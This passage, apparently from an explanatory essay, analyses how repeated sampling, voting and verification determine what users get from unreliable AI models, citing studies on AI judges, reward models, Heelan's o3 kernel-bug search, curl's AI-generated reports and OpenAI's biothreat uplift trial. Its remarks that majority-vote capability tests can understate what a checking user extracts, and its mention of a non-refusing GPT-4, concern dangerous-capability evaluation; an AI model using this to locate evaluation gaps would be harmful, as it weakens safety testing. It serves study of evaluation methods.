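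Models also give similar answers to requests that have no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, found that answers to open-ended prompts were strikingly similar, both within a single model and across different ones. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of their 38 models to 100 such prompts. In one case, GPT-4o-mini and IBM's Granite 4.1 built their jokes on the same pun about peanuts. Someone who asks five models for ideas may get five versions of one idea, which leaves even a good judge of ideas little to choose from.

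Similarity in meaning is a poor guide to shared mistakes, however. Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models whose open-ended answers were close in meaning shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers were far apart. They got a better signal from a compression program, which measured how much the patterns in one model's text helped to shorten the other's. The pairs with the least in common on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most.

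### When a second model helps

A second model is useful if it does better on the questions that the first one still fails. Iyengar makes this exact for a user with a fixed number of attempts, $N$. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two models' chances of success on a question, and let $w_A = (1-p_A)^N$ be the chance that model A fails it in all $N$ attempts. Giving some of the attempts to model B raises coverage exactly when

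$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_A \log(1-p_B)\bigr] < \mathbb{E}\bigl[w_A \log(1-p_A)\bigr]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions. The weight $w_A$ is close to zero on questions that A solves easily, so B's performance there hardly matters.

Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each question in one half of a test and no chance on the rest. Twenty attempts with A solve almost exactly half the questions. Model B has a 20% chance on each question A can't solve and no chance on the others. B's average score is 10% and A's is 25%, but ten attempts with each model solve 95% of the questions. A third model with a 60% chance on the same half as A would have a higher average score than either, but using it alongside A would solve practically no additional questions.

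Real models tend to resemble the third one. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two models would have raised coverage by about five percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

Numerical estimates are a partial exception, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate even if nobody can tell which is which. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked small open models for rough estimates and measured how many powers of ten each answer was from the reference answer. Averaging 30 answers from one model barely helped, because a model tended to miss in the same direction each time. Averaging one answer from each of five different models reduced the typical error from 1.95 powers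 of ten to 1.45, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five alone. An error of 1.45 powers of ten is still a factor of almost 30.

Models sometimes fail because they lack information that the user can supply. Two of the Colombian questions that nearly every model missed depended on a resolution that the prompt did not include. Pasting in the resolution's text might be a sensible remedy, unlike making more attempts or switching models.

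### Why voting fails where checking can succeed

A majority vote (strictly a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins) can pick the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread over dozens of alternatives, the right answer wins with enough votes. If one particular wrong answer appears 40% of the time, that answer wins instead, and adding votes makes this more certain. Ten attempts would still include at least one right answer 97% of the time.

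As the number of attempts grows, voting accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models on five benchmarks and found that this account predicted voting accuracy to within half a percentage point on average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the models averaged 34% with one attempt. With 30 attempts, at least one answer was right on 54% of the problems, but going from two votes to 30 raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

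Eleven of those models had to answer before explaining their reasoning. The other two reasoned first, and their errors were less correlated. Using 30 votes instead of one raised their average accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, so voting sometimes helps.

Another problem with a vote among different models is that weak models count as much as strong ones. On the Colombian questions, a vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5%. The vote still did better than eleven of the individual models and almost ten points better than their average, so it is a reasonable choice, but only for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

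Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers. This is weak evidence, because if fifteen people guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. A list of nearly every option also doesn't help the user, who already had the options.

Correlated errors therefore do the most harm to users who rely on agreement. If ten models cite the wrong article of law, a lawyer who can look up the relevant one can still succeed, as long as another model cites it and the lawyer gets to that answer. Checking the wrong answers takes some time, but they do not outvote the correct one. If a developer tests a dangerous skill by taking a majority vote over many attempts, the score may look generous but still leave out most of what a user who can check answers could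 get from the model.

The lawyer's advantage is a source of knowledge outside the models. A second AI model used as the checker might accept the same mistake the first keeps making.

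## How errors in checking limit what filtering can achieve

The programmer's test program made no mistakes. But with fewer pairs of dates, it might have accepted some broken versions, and with an error in its list of expected answers, it might have rejected the working version. Two rates describe how often a checker makes such mistakes. The *true acceptance rate*, $t$, is the share of correct candidates that it accepts, and the *false acceptance rate*, $f$, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts.

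A user who has just seen a candidate pass wants to know something else, which is how likely it is to be correct. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Suppose the model writes 1,000 versions of the function with $p = 0.1$, so that 100 work and 900 are broken. A checker with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ accepts 90 of the working versions and 90 of the broken ones. Nine in ten of its verdicts are right, but a version that passes has only a 50% chance of working. In general,

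$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Before the check, the odds that a version works are 1 to 9. Passing the check multiplies those odds by $t/f$, where $t$ is the share of right answers the checker accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Here $t/f$ is 9, so a version that passes is as likely to work as not. If the model is right only one time in a thousand, $t/f$ has to be above 999 before a passing answer is more likely right than wrong. A checker with $t = 0.9$ would then have to accept fewer than one in about 1,100 wrong answers.

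### Why more attempts do not raise the ceiling

The number of attempts does not appear in the precision formula. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the checker accepts something. It accepts each candidate with probability $s = pt + (1-p)f$, so it accepts at least one of $n$ candidates with probability $1-(1-s)^n$. If the user takes the first candidate that passes, or picks at random among all those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct one is

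$$\text{success} = \frac{pt}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^n\bigr).$$

Iyengar proves this formula for independent attempts at one question, where the outcome counts as a failure if no attempt passes. As $n$ grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so the success rate approaches the precision, $pt/s$, and cannot exceed it however many attempts are made. The table shows the results for $p = 0.1$ and $t = 0.9$.

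| False acceptance rate $f$ | Precision (the ceiling) | Success, 1 attempt | Success, 10 attempts | Success, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 9% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 9% | 59% | 91% |
| 0 | 100% | 9% | 61% | almost 100% |

With ten attempts, coverage is 65%, so the selection loss is about 6 percentage points at $f = 0.01$ and 48 at $f = 0.5$. With a hundred attempts, coverage is almost 100% and the losses grow to 9 and 83 points.

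A small $f$ barely lowers the success rate over a few attempts. Iyengar shows that the success rate is at most $n$ times $f$ lower than it would be with a checker that has the same $t$ but never accepts a wrong answer. Someone who makes ten attempts can therefore treat a checker with $f = 0.001$ as nearly perfect, but someone who makes ten thousand cannot, especially on problems where $p$ is tiny.

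A careless checker also ends the search sooner. Someone who keeps asking until an answer passes needs $1/s$ attempts on average, as Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show. In the example that is about two attempts at $f = 0.5$ and ten at $f = 0.01$, so getting a pass quickly is not always good news. Their analysis also implies that the gain from filtering is

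$$\text{precision} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s}.$$

A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often ($t = f$) therefore adds nothing. But $t-f$ is a poor way to compare two useful checkers, because $s$ also matters. At $p = 0.1$, a checker with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ has a difference of 0.8 and a precision of 50%, while one with $t = 0.5$ and $f = 0.001$ has a difference of about 0.5 and a precision of 98%.

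### False acceptances and false rejections

When users can easily make more attempts, a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection. Rejecting a correct answer means the user needs extra attempts. At $p = 0.1$ and $f = 0$, halving $t$ from 0.9 to 0.45 doubles the average search from 11 attempts to 22, but the final answer is still correct. Accepting a wrong answer ends the search with the wrong result. There is also usually more room to improve $f$ than $t$. Raising $t$ from 0.9 to 1 multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 1.1, while cutting $f$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies them by ten.

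Programs that compare a model's answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which is less harmful than accepting wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the checkers that developers use in training, reports that on mathematics at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are correct, and that they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of those differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation. Extra attempts make up for such rejections only if the model sometimes writes the correct answer in a form the checker accepts.

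With a single attempt, false rejections can matter more. Iyengar studied a software agent working on real issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with an AI checker that estimated the probability that each repair was correct. Submitting every repair solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only those that the checker rated at 0.5 or above solved 25.1%, because the checker rejected almost a quarter of the correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Using no filter worked best with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. This comparison treats a bad repair and no repair as equally bad, so a user who would lose more from a bad repair might still want the filter on a single attempt.

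### When accepting a wrong answer is costly

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the ceiling using two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each has its original tests and a much more thorough set of tests that other researchers added later. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the checker and the thorough ones to decide whether a program was really correct. They collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o.

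Many programs passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. One problem asked for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model's program did this but also turned every decimal into a whole number, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Precision was lower for weaker models. For some of them it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so with these tests as the checker, they could not match one attempt by GPT-4o however many attempts they made. Poor tests on some problems caused most of the effect. On HumanEval, precision was below 90% for 70 of the 150 problems in this part of the analysis.

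Stroebl and colleagues then tested how penalties for wrong answers change the best limit on attempts. The user takes the first program that passes, gaining one point if it is correct and losing a fixed number of points, between zero and eight, if it is wrong. Finding no passing program scores zero, and computing time is not counted. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all. For the Code Llama and Command models, false acceptances rose slowly with the number of attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed from the others.

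Extra attempts can do harm even though precision on any one question does not depend on the number of attempts. Precision differs between questions, and the questions that still have no accepted answer after several attempts are mostly hard ones, for which precision is lower. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model of easy and hard problems. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of the problems are easy, with $p = 0.87$, and the rest are hard, with $p = 0.13$. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

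With those figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first program fails the tests, there is an 83% chance that the problem is hard, so a program that passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. A program that passes on the third attempt is correct 42% of the time.

An attempt is worth making only if the odds that a passing program is correct exceed the harm from a wrong program divided by the benefit of a correct one. Those odds are about 5 to 1 on the first attempt, 1.4 to 1 on the second and 0.7 to 1 on the third. If the harm equals the benefit, the user should stop after two attempts. If the harm is four times the benefit, only the first attempt is worth making, and if it is ten times the benefit, the user shouldn't ask this model at all.

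*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts re-examined answers that had passed an automatic checker and found that a larger share were wrong when it had taken more attempts to get a pass. AI judges given the same task underestimated how many were wrong. A user who has rejected twenty answers to a question should therefore check the twenty-first more carefully than the first.

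### Wrong answers from weak and strong models

Accepted answers from weak models are wrong more often than those from strong models, even though a strong model's wrong answers are more likely to pass. Iyengar measured $f$, the share of wrong answers that pass, for 17 models on HumanEval, again using the original tests as the checker. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small, old open model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and rose almost perfectly in line with accuracy. A plausible explanation is that a weak model's broken programs tend to fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only on unusual ones that the tests leave out.

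Both findings can hold because a weak model produces many more wrong programs than a strong one. Suppose the weak model has $p = 0.1$ and $f = 0.015$, the strong one has $p = 0.85$ and $f = 0.31$, and the tests accept every correct program. If each model writes 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and about 14 wrong ones pass from the weak model, so 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. For the strong model, 850 correct programs and about 47 wrong ones pass, so 5% of its accepted programs are wrong.

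Inconsistent use of the term "false positive rate" adds to the confusion. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that pass. Iyengar describes the second result as a replication of the first, although they measure different things.

A checker's $f$ measured on one model may differ for a stronger one. If the checker gives a score, raising the pass mark may correct this. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the 8B version on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. When Iyengar reset the pass marks so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true for only nine, as expected by chance. A test program that only returns pass or fail has no pass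 mark to raise, so the user would have to write better tests.

### How quickly a worse checker loses its value

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) had a small open model with one billion parameters generate 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Hou then took a checker that could mark the answers correctly, reversed known shares of its verdicts at random, and used the altered verdicts to choose one answer per problem.

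| How Hou chose among the 32 answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checker that looks only at the answer's format | 21.3% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| No selection | 20.9% |

A checker that was right 90% of the time lost 43% of the benefit of a perfect one. A checker that was right 70% of the time did much worse than a simple vote, which takes the most common answer. A user with a poor checker may therefore do better to ignore it and use voting, at least where the model's errors vary enough for voting to work. The format check gave consistent results, but they provided almost no information about whether the answer was right.

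Applying the precision formula to the average score overestimates these results. With $p = 0.209$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, it predicts a ceiling of 70%, compared with the 53% that Hou measured. As with coverage, the cause is variation between questions. Precision rises steeply when $p$ is small and then levels off, so questions with a very low $p$ pull the average down more than easy ones raise it. Using the average $p$ for a whole benchmark therefore overestimates the precision of any checker with $t$ above $f$.

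Hou also used the degraded checkers to train the model. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that an accurate checker produced, while selection kept only 57% of its gain. Random errors mostly cancel out in training because it averages over thousands of verdicts, but a user choosing an answer relies on the verdicts for a handful of candidates. Wei's condition that a check should have low noise may therefore matter more to the user than to the developer, though this evidence comes from one small model on one benchmark. Averaging does not help when the checker measures the wrong thing, and training on format alone achieved only 30% and 16% of the improvement.

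### When a second check helps

A user with a mediocre checker can add a second one and keep only the candidates that pass both. If the two checkers make independent mistakes, this multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $t/f$ twice. With $p = 0.1$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, one check gives a precision of 50% and two give 90%. However, only 81% of correct candidates pass both checks, so the search takes longer. The mistakes are independent if a wrong answer that passes the first checker is no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the second. If the second checker always gives the same result as the first, precision stays at 50%.

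AI judges, language models that a user asks to assess an answer, are often closer to the second case. Iyengar used verdicts from eight of them on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.8. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for correct answers and 53.4% for wrong ones, and changed the final success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

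Extra verdicts did help on the science questions in GPQA. Taking the majority of nine verdicts cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. The success rate went up by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

The difference arises because voting on verdicts, like voting on answers, strengthens whichever one is more common, right or wrong. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the true and false acceptance rates for a majority of $k$ verdicts. Iyengar proves that, on a given question, voting lowers the ceiling exactly when

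$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's worked examples, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive enough to fool a judge three times out of four, and the rest rarely fool anyone. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers. With enough verdicts, the majority accepts every persuasive one, and $f$ rises to 60%. If the judges always agree on the correct answers and accept 90% of them, $t$ stays at 0.9, and at $p = 0.4$ precision falls from 56% to 50%.

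Choosing more varied judges only partly solves this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training run did not remove their shared errors. Kohli compared a vote of nine models with the best single model on three sets of questions about short texts. The vote was 0.2 percentage points better on one set, which is within the noise, and 6.5 and 2.5 points worse on the other two. Adding a different kind of check is more promising than adding another judge. For example, running a program on real inputs can expose a mistake that every judge missed when reading the code.

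### Combining many weak checkers

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that gives each checker a weight based on its estimated error rates, instead of counting all of them equally. If the checkers make independent mistakes, the odds that a candidate is correct after all the verdicts are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \prod_i r_i, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} t_i/f_i & \text{if checker } i \text{ accepts} \\ (1-t_i)/(1-f_i) & \text{if it rejects} \end{cases}$$

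A checker that accepts nearly everything has little influence when it accepts and can have a lot when it rejects.

This formula requires each checker's $t$ and $f$, and estimating them would normally take many answers already marked right or wrong. Weaver instead estimates them mostly from how often pairs of checkers agree. If checkers make mistakes independently, the accuracy of any two determines how often they agree, whether by chance or because both are right, so Weaver can work out each checker's accuracy from the agreement rates across all the pairs. It still needs answers to about 1% of the questions to estimate the average $p$, and it discards the least useful checkers.

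Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with 33 reward models and AI judges on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. On average over four benchmarks, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, the majority vote 72.2% and Weaver's choice 87.7%. Coverage was 91.9%, so Weaver cut the selection loss from almost 20 percentage points with majority voting to about four. A plain average of the scores from ten leading reward models reached only 69.1%, so the weighting seems to matter a lot.

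These results are impressive, but they may not carry over to other questions. Iyengar used the scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues released for answers by a slightly older Llama model. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score succeeded 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for AI judges. On a set of 646 GPQA questions, it succeeded only about 43% of the time, worse than the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of GPQA questions. The models and questions differ, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but a user could not have known beforehand which to expect.

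Kohli's results are also less encouraging. Weighting the nine models by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method for combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters, even when the method had access to the correct answers. One likely reason for the difference is that Kohli's models were about equally accurate on the main set of questions, which left little to gain from weighting them, whereas the individual checkers available to Weaver differed in success rate by up to 37.5 percentage points. Shared errors limit Weaver too. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional checker helped less, and attribute this to biases the checkers share on hard examples.

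### Taking any passing answer or the top-scored one

If a checker gives scores, the user can accept any answer above a pass mark or collect a batch and take the highest-scoring answer. With a pass mark, the success rate approaches the share of all passing answers that are correct, while taking the highest-scoring answer raises it towards the share that are correct at the very top of the scale, as Iyengar shows. Suppose half of all answers scoring above 6 out of 10 are correct, but 80% of those scoring 10 are. With enough attempts, taking the highest-scoring answer succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting any answer above 6.

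Picking the top-scored answer works badly if the checker gives its highest scores to wrong answers. If one rare mistake scores a perfect 10 and correct answers usually score 8 or 9, the top-scored answer in a batch of three is likely to be correct, because the mistake probably won't appear. In a batch of a thousand, the mistake almost certainly appears and is selected, so extra attempts make the result worse. A user can check for this problem by running the checker on questions with known answers and counting how many of the top-scored answers are correct.

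Choosing the software agent's top-scored repair worked better than using any pass mark Iyengar tried when there were two or more attempts, but the user must produce and score the whole batch first. With a pass mark, the user can stop at the first answer that passes, because a later pass on the same question is no more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, stopping there reduced computation by 5% to 25% with about the same success rate. Using the saved computation on problems that were still unsolved raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

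## What expertise adds to checking, and what checking costs

Rerunning a test program takes almost no effort and applies the same checks every time, while a person may spend fifteen minutes reading each candidate answer and grow less careful as the hours pass. Whether a model that is usually wrong can help that person depends on how quickly they can reject wrong answers and how much they lose when they believe one.

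### How an expert checks an answer

Suppose a diesel car won't start when its engine is hot, and a mechanic asks a model for ten possible causes. One answer is faulty spark plugs, which the mechanic rejects immediately because diesel engines don't have any. Another is a weak battery, but the mechanic measured the battery that morning and it was fine. A third is a bad relay, a small electrical switch. The mechanic tests this in two minutes by swapping the relay with the identical one that works the horn and trying the engine again. One answer names the right part but gives the wrong part number, which the mechanic ignores because the supplier will correct it. The mechanic would not ignore a wrong fuse rating, because it could start a fire.

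Rejecting the spark plugs on sight saves time. Comparing answers with known facts and designing a simple test lower the false acceptance rate $f$, because they expose wrong answers that sound plausible. Knowing which mistakes are harmless raises the true acceptance rate $t$, because a checker who rejects every flawed answer will discard some that would have worked. The car's owner could find all ten answers believable.

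*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial of beginners, similarly argues that people who already know biology can judge wrong outputs critically and ask more targeted questions. This is plausible, but the trial included no experts, so it did not measure the difference expertise makes.

### Reading, testing and experimenting

An expert can check an answer by reading it, running a test or doing a physical experiment. These methods differ a lot in how much time and money they take and in the kinds of errors they tend to produce.

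| Check | Cost of one more candidate | Delay | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Minutes to hours of an expert's time | Short | Accepting a plausible error |
| Running a test | Almost nothing, once someone has written the test | Seconds to minutes | Accepting an error that the test doesn't cover |
| Physical experiment | Materials, equipment and skilled labour | Days to months | Rejecting a correct answer because the experiment went wrong |

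An experiment can catch errors that reading can't, but a failed experiment is hard to interpret. If a new recipe for growing crystals produces none, the recipe may be wrong or the chemist may have used a dirty flask, so a clumsy experimenter has a low $t$. Finding out which explanation is right may take another week.

Experts can also turn a laborious check into a quick one, for example by writing a ten-line program that triggers a suspected fault. This takes skill, although models are starting to do it too.

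### What one correct answer costs

The expert accepts a correct candidate with probability $pt$ on each attempt, so getting one takes $1/(pt)$ candidates on average. Along the way the expert also accepts some wrong ones. Call these false leads, and suppose that the expert works on each until it turns out to be wrong. If generating a candidate costs $g$, reading it costs $r$ and following a false lead costs $L$, the average cost of one correct accepted answer is

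$$\frac{g+r}{pt} + \frac{f(1-p)}{pt}\,L.$$

Suppose the model is right 8% of the time, the expert accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and reading each answer takes 15 minutes. Generating the answers takes almost no time. On average, the expert reads about 14 answers before accepting a correct one, which takes 3.5 hours, and accepts 0.64 wrong ones along the way. If the expert would need 40 hours to solve the problem alone, that leaves 36.5 hours for following up wrong answers, so using the model saves time as long as each one takes less than about 57 hours to follow up.

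The table shows how this changes with the model's accuracy and the expert's false acceptance rate. In every row, $t$ is 0.9 and a reading takes 15 minutes.

| $p$ | $f$ | Reading time | False leads | The model saves time if a false lead costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 3.5 hours | 0.13 | 286 hours |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 3.5 hours | 0.64 | 57 hours |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 3.5 hours | 2.6 | 14 hours |
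| 0.02 | 0.05 | 14 hours | 2.7 | 10 hours |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 56 hours | 11 | Never saves time |

Expertise helps here mostly by lowering $f$, the share of wrong answers the user accepts. Someone who accepts 20% of wrong answers spends no more time reading than someone who accepts 1%, but follows twenty times as many false leads. However good the user is at spotting errors, with these figures the reading alone takes more than 40 hours once the model is right less than about one time in 144.

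Rejecting answers on sight extends that limit. If the expert can dismiss nine in ten wrong answers within a minute each and reads only the rest in full, the reading time at $p = 0.08$ falls from 3.5 hours to about 47 minutes.

Reading answers before testing them is most useful when the test is slow. Suppose the expert can find out whether an answer is right only by running a week-long experiment. Testing candidates without reading them would take 12.5 experiments on average to find one that works. Reading them first and testing only those that seem right cuts this to 1.6, so 3.5 hours of reading saves almost 11 weeks. With the same figures, reading first saves time whenever a test takes longer than about 19 minutes. If a test takes ten seconds, it is faster to test every candidate without reading.

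The formula optimistically assumes that the expert eventually discovers every false lead and that the model can solve the problem at all. If the expert never discovers the false leads, the precision formula applies, and 39% of the answers this expert accepts are wrong. An expert who reads 30 candidates has an 89% chance of accepting a correct one if $p = 0.08$, but if the model never gets this problem right, the expert has wasted 7.5 hours plus whatever went into pursuing false leads.

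If the expert could not solve a problem alone in any reasonable time, the 40-hour comparison no longer applies. The model is then worth using whenever the answer justifies the effort of finding it, even if that effort is large.

### One expert reading a hundred runs

The 8% figure comes from a real test that Heelan (2025) describes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. Heelan, a security researcher, had already found a security flaw by hand in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He gave o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw and ran it 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and reported something false in 28. (These add up to 102, so at least one count must be slightly off.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never did.

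The model was wrong in 92% of runs, but most of those runs reported no flaw, so they gave an expert nothing to read. Only 36 runs produced a report, and 8 of those were right, so an expert would read four or five reports for each correct one. At 15 minutes a report, that would take a little over an hour.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once. But another report described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, and that flaw turned out to be real. He puts the ratio of signal to noise in this case at about 1 to 50. At 15 minutes a report, that would mean more than 12 hours of reading.

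The new flaw is better evidence of what an expert can do, because Heelan had to recognise it without already knowing the answer. For the first problem, he knew the answer and only had to match reports against it. He had recently been examining the same code, which must have helped. He also used his expertise in setting the question, by choosing which code to supply and telling the model what kind of flaw to look for.

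In a reply to a reader, Heelan wrote that if there is some way to verify solutions, it does not matter that 99% of the model's output is nonsense. That is right when a program does the checking, but a person who spends 15 minutes reading each report would need 25 hours on average to find a good one.

### When someone else has to do the checking

Heelan read the output of his own runs. Someone who generates candidates for another person to check has much less reason to be selective. This happened to curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads its development, puts the number of curl installations at perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure*.

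From 2019, curl paid rewards for reports of security flaws, spending a little over $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then AI models made convincing reports almost effortless to write. Senders lost nothing if a report was wrong, but curl's volunteers and staff had to read every one. The share of reports they confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, as Stenberg recounts.

In his *Daniel's week* email of 20 December 2025, Stenberg reported twelve submissions in a week, none of them confirmed, and wrote that he felt he had done nothing but handle security reports. In his 27 December email, he reported nine more, of which one was real. He wrote that some took a substantial time to debunk and that the longest was 736 lines long.

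Curl tried to make senders do more of the work. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg added a form requiring senders to declare any use of AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned senders could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

During the same period, other people were using AI to find real flaws in curl. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team a list of more than 200 possible problems, which he had found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg (2025) reports in *A new breed of analyzers* that the team merged about 50 fixes from the list. Most of the remaining items were minor or debatable, and few were completely false. The team already ran several conventional code analysers and fixed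 everything they flagged, so those tools had missed the problems Rogers found.

Rogers certainly chose a good tool and knew how to use it, but Stenberg does not say how many findings Rogers discarded before sending the list, so the tool itself may explain much of the difference. A skilled sender can also have a low rate of serious findings. An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in 2026, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. By the time of Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026, the team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

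The quality of ordinary reports then improved sharply. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), by April 2026 15% or 16% of reports were again being confirmed as vulnerabilities, even though almost all of them involved AI. Maintainers of many other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. Reports now often include a short program that triggers the fault. Producing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two.

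Models still often misjudge which errors matter. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the curl team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining claim was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 91% of the claims identified a real problem, but 11% identified a vulnerability. Part of that gap comes from curl's decision to stop treating far-fetched scenarios as vulnerabilities. The maintainers took several days to separate the vulnerabilities from the ordinary bugs.

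Better reports did not reduce the curl team's total work. At a confirmation rate of 5%, the team reads 20 reports for each vulnerability, and at 15% it reads about seven. But by mid-2026 reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, more than one a day on average, and the team also had to fix each real flaw and publish an advisory. The maintainers were so worn out that they accepted no vulnerability reports in July. They could not refuse reports permanently, because some matter. One report that autumn led the team to bring a release forward. Stenberg (2026) rates the flaw HIGH in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, a rating curl had last used in 2023.

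### Whether experts gain more than other users

If checking skill determines how much a user gets from an unreliable model, experts should gain more than beginners from the same model. An early test of this was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone wrote answers to the same five research tasks, and specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model.

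| Average gain from GPT-4, out of ten | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts gained more than the students on both measures, but none of the gains was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each half, the study could have detected only very large effects. Only the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, and that difference alone could explain their larger gains. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested a 2023 model on written answers, without tools such as web browsing. Later trials have found large gains for novices on some written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them.

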